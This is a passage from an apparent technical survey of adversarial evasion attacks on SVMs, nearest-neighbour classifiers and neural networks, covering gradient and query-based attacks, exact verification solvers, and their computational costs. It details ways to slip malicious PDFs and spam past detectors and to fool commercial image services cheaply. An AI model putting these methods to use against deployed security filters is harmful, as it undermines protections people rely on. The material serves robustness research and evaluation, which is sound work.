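∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

An attacker lowers the score by moving the input against this gradient. Each malicious support vector pushes the input directly away from itself, and each legitimate one pulls it closer.

With s support vectors and d features, calculating the distances takes about sd multiplications, and summing the support vectors' contributions to the gradient takes about as many again, so each step takes O(sd) time. For 1,000 support vectors and 784 pixels, that is roughly 1.6 million multiplications. An attack of 500 steps needs about 800 million, which one processor core can do in about a second. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector at every point, so the attacker never has to recalculate it.

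More training data usually means more support vectors. *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2024) cites a result that the number of support vectors, s, approaches 2nE for n training examples and a non-zero error rate E. With 100,000 examples and a 5% error rate, the model would keep about 10,000 support vectors, and each step would take ten times as long as in the example above.

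### The gradient-descent attack

Biggio and colleagues search for the lowest score within the distance d_max by moving the input a fixed distance against the gradient at each step. If a step takes the input beyond d_max, they return it to the nearest allowed point. The attack stops when a step barely lowers the score.

This search can wander into regions with no training data, where the score means little and may be almost flat. To prevent this, the attacker can subtract a term that grows as the input gets closer to known legitimate examples, and minimise:

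g(x) − (λ/n) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples, h controls how far each one's influence extends, and λ sets the weight of the term. The term adds work proportional to n × d to each step. In their malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues limited this work by using only the 50 nearest legitimate examples.

In the experiment with handwritten 3s and 7s, the target was a linear SVM trained on 100 images. With λ = 0, the score of a 3 fell quickly, but the altered image barely resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

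The second experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, represented by counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, up to a total of 50. Each detector's threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files.

An attacker with full knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVM with 5 to 10 additions. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either, because their scores were so flat that the search often stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term made the neural networks and the SVM with the narrower kernel (γ = 1) much easier to evade. It made the attack on the linear SVM less effective, since that attack already worked without it.

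Attackers with limited knowledge trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target and succeeded only slightly less often than attackers with full knowledge. The attack required only 100 queries, apart from the final test of each file.

### How a narrow kernel misdirects the search

Suppose a classifier has one feature, b = 0, and two support vectors with equal weights, a malicious one at 0 and a legitimate one at 3. The decision boundary is at 1.5 for any γ, so an attacker starting at −0.5 has to raise the feature by 2 to reach it.

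With γ = 0.1, the slope at −0.5 is −0.11, so the attacker raises the feature and eventually reaches the boundary. With γ = 1, the similarity to the legitimate example is only about 0.000005, so that example has almost no effect on the slope. The slope is then +0.78, so the attacker lowers the feature and moves away from both examples. The score approaches zero but never reaches it. The attacker's direction changes at γ = ln(7)/12, or about 0.16.

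Han and Rubinstein (2017) identified this problem in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* and measured its effect on real data. The table shows their results for SVMs that distinguish handwritten 3s from 4s. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted digit within 30 steps. The last column refers to the attack on 3s and gives the share of support vectors that have a support vector from the other class within 2/√γ.

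| γ | Accuracy without attack | 3s turned into 4s | 4s turned into 3s | Support vectors near the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A narrower kernel made the attack fail far more often without reducing accuracy. The values in the last column fall along with the success rate, so a designer can estimate how well gradient descent will work by measuring distances between support vectors, without running any attacks. The effect was weaker on a spam dataset, where the share of spam that got through fell from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100.

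### Robustness or an obstacle to one search method

In the one-feature example, a narrow kernel gives no robustness, because the boundary stays at 1.5. For any γ, binary search between the input and the legitimate example would find the boundary to within 0.01 in nine evaluations. With many features, the same search still finds an evading input, though not necessarily a close one.

A classifier for the ten digits gives each digit its own score, and lowering the top score f₁ may also lower the runner-up's score f₂. Han and Rubinstein's alternative attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ instead. When both scores are positive, this means moving against ∇f₁ − (f₁/f₂)∇f₂, so if f₁ is ten times f₂, ∇f₂ gets ten times the weight of ∇f₁. Each step needs two gradients rather than one.

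On ten-digit SVMs with γ = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time and the ratio method 100% of the time. The ratio method's average L1 change was about 18, slightly less than the 19 to 21 it needed against linear SVMs. The narrow kernel therefore hindered gradient descent but did not make the classifier harder to fool.

The ratio method succeeded only 71.2% of the time on another digit dataset, where the runner-up's score was always negative, though gradient descent succeeded just 38.2% of the time. The method can't be used with two classes, because one score is the negative of the other and the ratio is always −1, so it doesn't show how robust the SVMs in the table are.

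Some kernel machines may be genuinely harder to fool than neural networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared the two using gradient attacks and SPSA, a query-only attack that helps to reveal misleading gradients. They concluded that kernel machines are more robust than ordinarily trained networks. On tasks with more than two classes, their accuracy under attack was in some cases up to 40 percentage points higher. However, SPSA also follows estimated slopes, and none of these attacks can rule out an evading input closer to the original than those they find.

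### Many attacks in parallel

The best settings for a gradient attack, such as the step size, vary from model to model. Meyers and colleagues tested many settings at once on SVMs with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels, running each attack on its own core of a 128-core processor. Their grid of distance limits, step sizes, iteration limits and batch sizes has 640 combinations, or five per core. Running the attacks in parallel quickly identifies which settings work, though it doesn't speed up any single attack.

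The error rate an attack caused correlated less with attack time (0.18) than with the distance limit (0.34) or the step size (0.54). Some attacks found strong evading inputs in milliseconds.

The correlation is weak partly because the grid includes settings that cannot succeed within the maximum of 1,000 steps. Effective attacks on the Gaussian kernel needed to change features by about 0.5 standard deviations, but 1,000 steps of at most 0.0001 each can change a feature by only 0.1. Most of the tests used artificial data that a linear boundary could separate, so the millisecond timings may not hold for harder problems.

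### One nearest neighbour

A one-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. It has no weights, so an attacker with full knowledge of it has the training set. An attacker limited to queries has to explore the boundary piece by piece, which is why the query lower bound described earlier holds.

To evade the classifier, an input z has to move by some δ until it is at least as close to an opposite-class example xⱼ as to every example xᵢ of its own class:

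‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖²

The ‖δ‖² terms on the two sides cancel, leaving a linear condition on δ. Finding the smallest δ that meets all these conditions is a convex quadratic program, so it takes polynomial time. The attacker solves one program for each opposite-class example and keeps the smallest δ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, used this to compute the exact minimum, which is NP-hard to find for tree ensembles.

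Suppose the input is at (0, 0), its own class has examples at (0, 0) and (3, 1), and the other class has one at (4, 0). An attacker who moves straight towards (4, 0) must reach (3, 0), because the example at (3, 1) is closer up to that point. The quadratic program finds (2, −1), which is equally far from all three examples and only 2.24 from the start.

Solving every program would still be slow. An MNIST image has about 54,000 opposite-class training examples, and a commercial solver took 20 seconds on a single program with only 6,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this work with a quick lower bound. To become closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ, the input must at least reach the plane halfway between them, at a distance of:

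(‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

In the example, this gives 2 for the plane between (4, 0) and (0, 0) and 2.12 for the one between (4, 0) and (3, 1), so this program cannot find an evading input closer than 2.12. An attacker who already has an evading input at a distance of 2 can skip the program. By starting with the nearest opposite-class examples and skipping programs in this way, Wang and colleagues solved an average of 2.53 programs per image. They also used a solver that exploits the fact that only a few of the conditions affect the answer.

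The exact attack took 8.3 seconds per image when run on one image at a time. Solving only the first program gave changes about 3% larger than the minimum on average, and moving straight towards an opposite-class example gave changes 24% larger.

Although the optimal attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier was quick to compute, the classifier was harder to fool than an ordinary convolutional network. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified 27.1% of MNIST images, compared with at least 81.7% for the convolutional network.

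All this assumes that the classifier uses L2 distance to find neighbours. The attacker can still measure the change by L1 or L∞, which turns each quadratic program into a linear one. If the classifier itself uses L1 distance, the conditions are no longer linear. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether an evading input exists within a given distance is NP-complete, both in this case and for yes/no features when distance is the number of features that differ. In practice, solvers still handled one-neighbour problems with hundreds of features and thousands of training examples in under two minutes.

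### More than one neighbour

The prediction of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier depends on which k of the n training examples are closest to the input. Each set of k examples has its own convex region of inputs, defined by k(n − k) linear conditions, because each member of the set must be closer to the input than every example outside it. There are up to "n choose k" regions. Many are empty, but an attacker may not know which without checking.

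For any fixed k, an exact search under L2 distance takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with k. Barceló and colleagues show that this growth is probably unavoidable, because the problem is W[1]-hard in k. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the data size multiplied by some function of k.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, search only the regions that contain the nearest opposite-class training examples, usually 50 of them. Against a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, this search found smaller changes than three rival attacks on all nine datasets.

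Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, use gradient descent instead of regions. They choose a few nearby training examples from each class and move the input towards those with the wrong label and away from those with the right one, updating the chosen examples every 20 steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, also use gradients, but get them from a differentiable approximation of the classifier's output.

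Sitawarin and Wagner compared their attack with the 50-region search on 3s and 5s, using 2,000 training images. The times are totals for 100 images.

| k | Possible sets of neighbours | 50-region search: average L2 change | Time | Gradient attack: average L2 change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.48 | 2 h | 2.75 | 5 min |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 2.99 | 11 h | 2.97 | 5 min |
| 5 | 265 trillion | 3.25 | 44 h | 3.09 | 5 min |

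The region search always checks 50 regions, but it slows down as k grows because each region has more conditions. Those 50 regions also make up a smaller share of the possible regions, which helps explain why the gradient attack finds smaller changes for k = 3 and k = 5.

For k = 1, Yang and colleagues' exact attack took 30 hours, or 18 minutes per image. Wang and colleagues solved the same kind of problem about 130 times faster on different hardware, even with 30 times as many training images. Most of the 30 hours were therefore due to the solver and the lack of screening rather than the difficulty of the problem.

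The average change in the table grows with k, but this doesn't prove that larger k makes the classifier more robust. Wang and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the minimum change for a classifier of 0s and 8s. From k = 1 to k = 9, the upper bound rose from 2.49 to 3.79, while the lower bound fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18, so the true minimum could have moved in either direction.

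A weak attack can reverse a comparison between models. Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack needed an average change of 3.32 to fool a five-neighbour classifier trained on all of MNIST. This made the classifier look more robust than a neural network trained to resist attacks, for which the average was 2.83. Their improved attack needed only 2.19 against the five-neighbour classifier.

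## Neural networks with known weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. In the most common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. This rule, max(0, y), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

A neural network's score has a nonzero gradient at almost every input, so an attacker who knows the weights can follow the gradient and often find an evading input in a fraction of a second. Finding the closest evading input, or proving that none exists within a given distance, is much harder, and the best solvers still fail to do it for many image classifiers.

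### A classifier made of linear pieces

Every ReLU neuron is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs zero. Once the attacker fixes which neurons are on, the network computes only weighted sums of weighted sums, so it is a linear classifier for the inputs that produce that on-off pattern. Those inputs form a convex region with flat sides, because each neuron adds one linear condition.

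Within one region, the attacker can find the nearest evading input with a convex program, as for a linear classifier. An exact attack could solve one program per pattern and keep the closest answer. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Most of these patterns cannot occur, especially when the input has few features. A single layer of 300 neurons divides a five-feature input space into at most about 20 billion regions. Checking them all at a millisecond each would still take more than seven months.

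### Why the exact question is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear limits on its inputs and outputs. Like the proof for tree ensembles, theirs translates 3-SAT. A version for evasion gives each true-or-false variable a feature x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and adds up two kinds of penalty:

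- For each condition, max(0, 1 − t), where t is the sum of its three terms. A variable counts as x, and a negated variable as 1 − x.
- For each variable, x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The total is zero only if every feature is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition holds. The second condition in the earlier puzzle was that a is false, b is false or c is true. Setting a and b to 1 and c to 0 gives t = 0 and a penalty of 1. Setting all three to 1 gives a total penalty of zero, which solves the puzzle.

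Suppose a filter uses this total as its score and blocks anything above zero, and every feature starts at 0.5. The filter blocks this starting input, and every permitted input is within an L∞ distance of 0.5 from it. An evading input therefore exists within that distance exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network needs only one neuron per condition and two per variable, so a fast exact attack would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The formula that *Reluplex* gives for keeping features near 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5, but the distance formula above corrects this, so the result still holds.

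Networks built this way can still be easy to analyse at moderate sizes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four solvers correctly answered all 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, which were encoded as ReLU networks and had up to 100 variables each.

### How solvers avoid checking every piece

Take a toy network with one feature x and two neurons, whose score is 0.3 + 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 0.2). The original input is x = 0, which scores 0.1, and the attacker can change x by up to 1. A solver can describe the second neuron with a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The sum x + 0.2 must lie between −0.8 and 1.2, so the neuron's output h satisfies:

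h ≥ 0, h ≥ x + 0.2, h ≤ 1.2a, h ≤ x + 0.2 + 0.8(1 − a)

These limits force h to equal x + 0.2 when a = 1 and zero when a = 0. With one such switch per neuron, the whole network can be written as a MILP, like the one for tree ensembles.

The solver first lets a take fractional values. At x = 0, setting a to 0.5 allows h to reach 0.6, although the real neuron outputs only 0.2. The lowest score the solver finds is then 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. This is only a lower bound, so the solver splits the problem into two cases:

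- If the second neuron is off, x is at most −0.2 and the score is always 0.3.
- If it is on, x is at least −0.2 and the lowest score is 0.1, at x = 0.

Both values are above zero, so no evading input exists within a distance of 1. The solver needed two cases instead of four because it never had to decide whether the first neuron was on.

Real solvers save work in the same way, by calculating the range of sums each neuron can receive from the permitted inputs. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron needs no switch. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the Reluplex solver in these terms, with each split creating one problem per state of a neuron.

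Reluplex also delays splitting. It searches for an input while temporarily letting some neurons break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the solver to work out the states of all the others. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

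A larger permitted distance leaves more neurons undecided. On one network with 300 neurons, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per feature would alter the answer for a particular input. It took 221 seconds for 0.025, 22 minutes for 0.05 and about four hours for 0.1. An attacker who wants the minimum distance can run these checks in a binary search, but the checks at larger distances may take most of the time.

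### Solver times from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. In a preliminary test on eight simple queries, Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each.

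They then checked safety properties, such as whether the network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. As in evasion, the solver looks for an input within certain limits that produces a wrong output. The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties, so the table can compare Reluplex with PyRAT, a solver from the French research institute CEA-List.

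| Property | Result | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Holds | 5.4 h | 3.2 s |
| 6 | Holds | 50 h | 10.3 s |
| 7 | Violated | timed out | 1.8 s |
| 8 | Violated | 11 h | 1.4 s |
| 9 | Holds | 28 h | 2.1 s |
| 10 | Holds | 5.5 h | 1.6 s |

Some of this improvement comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor. The strongest solvers in the competition combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds, which they calculate on graphics processors. The next table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on networks of different sizes.

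| Network | Questions | Proved safe | Found a violation | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes, 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes, 17 convolutional layers | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Seven-layer image classifiers trained to be provably robust | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers, 2 or 3 layers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
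| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a question's difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. Several benchmarks also exclude easy questions. In earlier runs, α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out after 1,000 seconds on 36 of the 60 questions about the provably robust classifiers. It timed out on 5% of the full set of 60,000 questions about the same models.

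Evading inputs took far less time to find than proofs. On the smaller of the two 100-class networks, α,β-CROWN usually needed about 19 seconds for a proof and one second for an evading input. The solver SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor, proved nothing about either 100-class network but found as many evading inputs as the winner, typically in about a second each.

The benchmark's designers deliberately kept some images with known evading inputs, so those inputs may have been relatively easy to find. Another benchmark contains evading inputs hidden where gradient attacks are likely to miss them. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

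Proofs are also harder to check than evading inputs. The solver ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find an evading input, so a wrong proof might have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, treats the network as linear and changes every feature by the full permitted amount ε:

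x' = x − ε · sign(∇g(x))

The attacker runs one forward pass to compute the score g(x), one backward pass to compute its gradient, and another forward pass to check whether x' evades. For a network with several classes, the attacker usually raises a loss instead of lowering a score. The loss increases as the network's probability for the correct class decreases.

The method fails if the gradient changes too much along the way. Suppose a network has the score 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ + 3·max(0, x₂ − 0.5), the original input is (0, 0), and each feature can change by up to 1. The gradient at the start is (−1, −1), so the attack jumps to (1, 1). The neuron turns on when x₂ passes 0.5, and the score at (1, 1) is 0.7, which is still above zero.

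Projected gradient descent (PGD) works much like Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines. It takes smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. With steps of 0.25, PGD evades the toy network after four steps:

| Steps taken | Input | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.7 | (−1, −1) |
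| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.45 | (−1, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | −0.3 | not needed |

The third step raises the score but also shows that x₂ has gone too far, so the fourth step lowers x₂ again. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The forward pass at the start of each step also checks the result of the previous step, so the attack needs only one extra forward pass at the end, or nine passes in total.

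### Searching for the smallest change

PGD found an evading input at an L∞ distance of 1, but raising x₁ to 0.7 and x₂ to 0.5 would have been enough. To find a smaller change that still evades, the attacker could rerun PGD at different distances in a binary search. Ten runs of 100 steps would take about 2,000 passes.

A minimum-norm attack adjusts the permitted distance as it searches. Scionis and colleagues' attack, APGD_min, starts with the distance formula for linear classifiers. Here the score is 1.2 and the absolute values of the gradient add up to 2, so the first estimate is 0.6. No input within 0.6 evades the network, so the attack allows a larger distance. When it finds an evading input, it reduces the permitted distance towards that input's distance from the original and keeps searching. It keeps the best evading input found so far, and its adjustments shrink over time.

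One run of 500 steps takes about 1,000 passes, and the result is still only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

### From passes to operations

If a network needs 4 billion arithmetic operations for a forward pass and twice as many for a backward pass, each gradient step takes 12 billion operations and 100 steps take 1.2 trillion. The table is based on a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second, and it leaves out final checks.

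| Attack on one image | Passes | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 2 | 12 billion | 1.2 ms |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 1.2 trillion | 0.12 s |
| Minimum-norm attack, 500 steps | 1,000 | 6 trillion | 0.6 s |
| Combination of attacks | 12,000 | 72 trillion | 7.2 s |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points | 200,000 | 1,200 trillion | 2 min |

For a fixed number of steps, these times depend on the network's size and hardly at all on its robustness. An exact solver's time depends heavily on how many neurons are undecided, so two networks of the same size can take very different times to verify.

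The last row gives the setting used to remove images from the transformer benchmark if PGD could turn them into evading inputs. Many of the removed images probably required less computation than this, since an attacker can stop at the first success.

### Restarts and combinations of attacks

When PGD gets stuck, a common remedy is to restart it from random points within the permitted distance. If each start has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 starts succeeds is 92%. The computation grows in proportion to the number of starts, but they can run in parallel.

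An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong class. In a ten-class network, an untargeted attack may move towards the second most likely class even if the boundary with another class is closer. The attacker can instead run a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes, which takes nine times the computation.

Restarts don't help if the attack has the same weakness at every starting point. Attackers therefore combine methods with different losses or update rules and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack, for example, runs two versions of PGD with different losses, a third gradient attack that looks for small changes, and a search that uses only the network's scores.

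### Masked gradients

A network's gradient can be useless to an attacker even if an evading input is close by. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 10 points, and the network converts this lead into probabilities with the usual exponential function. The wrong class gets a probability of about 0.00005, and the loss has a small but usable gradient.

Multiplying all the final scores by 100 leaves the predicted class of every input unchanged, so evading inputs are exactly as close as before. But the lead grows to 1,000 points, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this probability and the gradient both round to zero. The attack therefore never changes the input, and a tester who reports only its success rate would conclude that the network is perfectly robust.

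The attacker can avoid this by using the difference between the final scores, which still has a gradient. One of the losses in AutoAttack also divides this difference by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the loss.

Other masked gradients come from operations such as rounding pixel values before classification. Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so an ordinary backward pass returns nothing useful. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass. The gradient is then only approximate, but each attack step takes about as long as before.

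Both problems resemble the one caused by the narrow Gaussian kernel, which misdirects gradient descent without moving the decision boundary. More steps of the same attack would not help, but a different loss or gradient may solve the problem without adding computation per step.

### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

Researchers often give a new attack more passes or better settings than the attacks they compare it with, so it is hard to tell which is better. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under common conditions, in over 800 configurations. The targets were classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger collection. Very few attacks outperformed the rest, and programming problems prevented many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

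*AttackBench* gives every attack the same limit on passes and scores it against the best result that any attack found for each image. The score compares areas under the curve of accuracy against distance. Suppose attack A finds distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 on three images, and attack B finds 1.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The best results are 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. Both attacks score 0.857, but keeping the better result for each image gives a score of 1. The score does not account for closer evading inputs that every attack missed.

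Scionis and colleagues built on this by asking how to divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks. They used seven minimum-norm methods, some of which work only for certain distances. Each method could run once normally, up to five more times from random starting points if it supported restarts, and nine times towards particular wrong classes. At 1,000 passes per run, doing all of these runs would take up to 15,000 passes per method for each image.

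Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds a new run or lengthens one already chosen, picking whichever improves the score most per extra pass. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 passes because longer runs rarely improved the result.

They chose the combinations using 17 classifiers that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks, then tested the combinations on another 13, with 1,000 images per classifier. The table shows the average percentage score on the 13 test classifiers. The last two columns show how often the 12,000-pass combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

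| Distance | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Over all distances | At AutoAttack's usual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83 | 98.94 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.83 | 99.56 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.29 | 99.57 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Tripling the budget therefore made little difference, especially under L∞, where researchers have already tuned attacks extensively. The gains varied between models. For one ImageNet classifier under L2, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, while the new combination reduced it to 16.8% with 4,000 passes and 15.5% with 12,000. For one CIFAR-10 classifier under L∞, AutoAttack and the new combination, at all three budgets, gave the same accuracy, 67.8%.

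AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the classifier, so it takes longer to test a robust classifier than a weak one of the same size, even though each step takes no longer. Under L∞, it averaged 192 passes per image on a classifier that it fooled every time and 6,691 on the one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

Testing at a single distance can also give a misleading ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. Minimum-norm attacks avoid this problem and sometimes let the tester end a comparison early. Extra passes can only lower a classifier's measured robustness, so if its curve after 4,000 passes is below another's after 12,000, the tester can reject it without running the other 8,000.

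These results cover only gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations don't reliably evaluate classifiers that mask their gradients or contain steps without useful gradients.

### When one gradient step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step almost always works against networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Their inputs have L2 length √d, where d is the number of features. With high probability, the score is about 1 in absolute value, and a step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the right direction, changes its sign.

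The step is small relative to the input because the input's length grows with d, while the distance to the boundary stays about the same. With 784 features, the input has a length of 28, so a step of length 1 is 3.6% of it. With the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 image, the same step is 0.26%. The gradient also has to stay roughly constant along the step, or the attack could fail as it did on the toy network.

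Daniely and Schacham showed that gradient descent finds evading inputs for random ReLU networks with fewer neurons than features. Bubeck and colleagues then proved that one step is enough for these networks, and also for much wider ones if a smooth activation function replaces the ReLU. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider range of activation functions. As the numbers of features and neurons grow, the step becomes negligible relative to the input but still changes the sign of the network's output with high probability. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies networks with more layers.

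These theorems don't cover trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data. But they show that a network can be easy to evade without any flaw in its training data or method, since random networks aren't trained at all. This may help explain why one or a few gradient steps often fool networks that weren't trained to resist attacks.

Robust training can remove the property that the theorems rely on. The CIFAR-10 classifier above still labelled 67.8% of images correctly after attacks that used thousands of passes, within a distance chosen to keep the changes hard to see. For those images, either no evading input exists within that distance or the attacks failed to find one, and only an exact solver could determine which.

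## Neural networks reached only through queries

An attacker who can't see a network's weights has to estimate its gradient from queries or search without a gradient. The query guarantees for convex classes don't carry over to deep networks, so the query counts in this section are measurements of particular attacks.

### The price of a missing gradient

The standard estimate is the central finite difference. For feature i, the attacker queries the input with that feature raised by a small amount h and again with it lowered by h, then calculates:

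slope ≈ [g(x + heᵢ) − g(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is the direction that changes only feature i. The error shrinks with h², whereas the error of a one-sided difference shrinks with h. Each gradient estimate takes two queries per feature. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 100 steps of gradient descent would take about 30 million.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this approach usable on large images in two ways. The attack estimates the slopes of 128 values at a time, using 256 queries, and updates those values immediately instead of waiting for the full gradient. It also designs the change as a 32 × 32 image, then enlarges it to the size of the original and adds it, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072 for a 299 × 299 image.

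The attack evaded Inception-v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes per image. The average L2 change was 1.20. An attack with access to the network's weights succeeded on every image with an average change of 0.37.

A smaller search space may contain no evading input at all. This happened with a picture of a bagel, so the researchers enlarged the search space to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 during the attack. They also made the task harder by requiring the network to classify the picture as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, and it never succeeded without the gradual enlargement.

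### Estimating the slope along random directions

An attacker can also change all the features at once in a random direction. For the linear score with weights (3, −1, 2, 0.5) used earlier, the attacker can use two queries to find that the score rises by 1.75 per unit along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The steepest possible slope is 3.775, so moving the opposite way lowers the score 46% as fast as the best direction would. Estimating the full gradient would take eight queries.

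*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this idea called natural evolution strategies. The attacker samples n random directions, measures the slope along each with a pair of queries, and adds up the directions weighted by their slopes. PGD then uses this sum in place of the true gradient.

The estimate is rough when n, the number of directions, is much smaller than d, the number of features. A step along it then lowers the score only about √(n/d) times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. For 50 directions and 150,528 features, that is 1.8%. But the attacker can take about 3,000 such steps with the queries needed for one central-difference gradient. If the slope were constant, those steps together would lower the score about 55 times as much as a single exact step. The attacker can also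 stop as soon as the input evades.

An attack often doesn't need an accurate gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's components is enough to evade image classifiers more than 70% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how the number of queries rises as the classifier reveals less. They attacked Inception-v3, changing each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each attack had to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, picked at random. The last two columns are based on one commercial classifier's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries and the 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image service.

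| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Price | Time at the rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 min |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 min |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 h |

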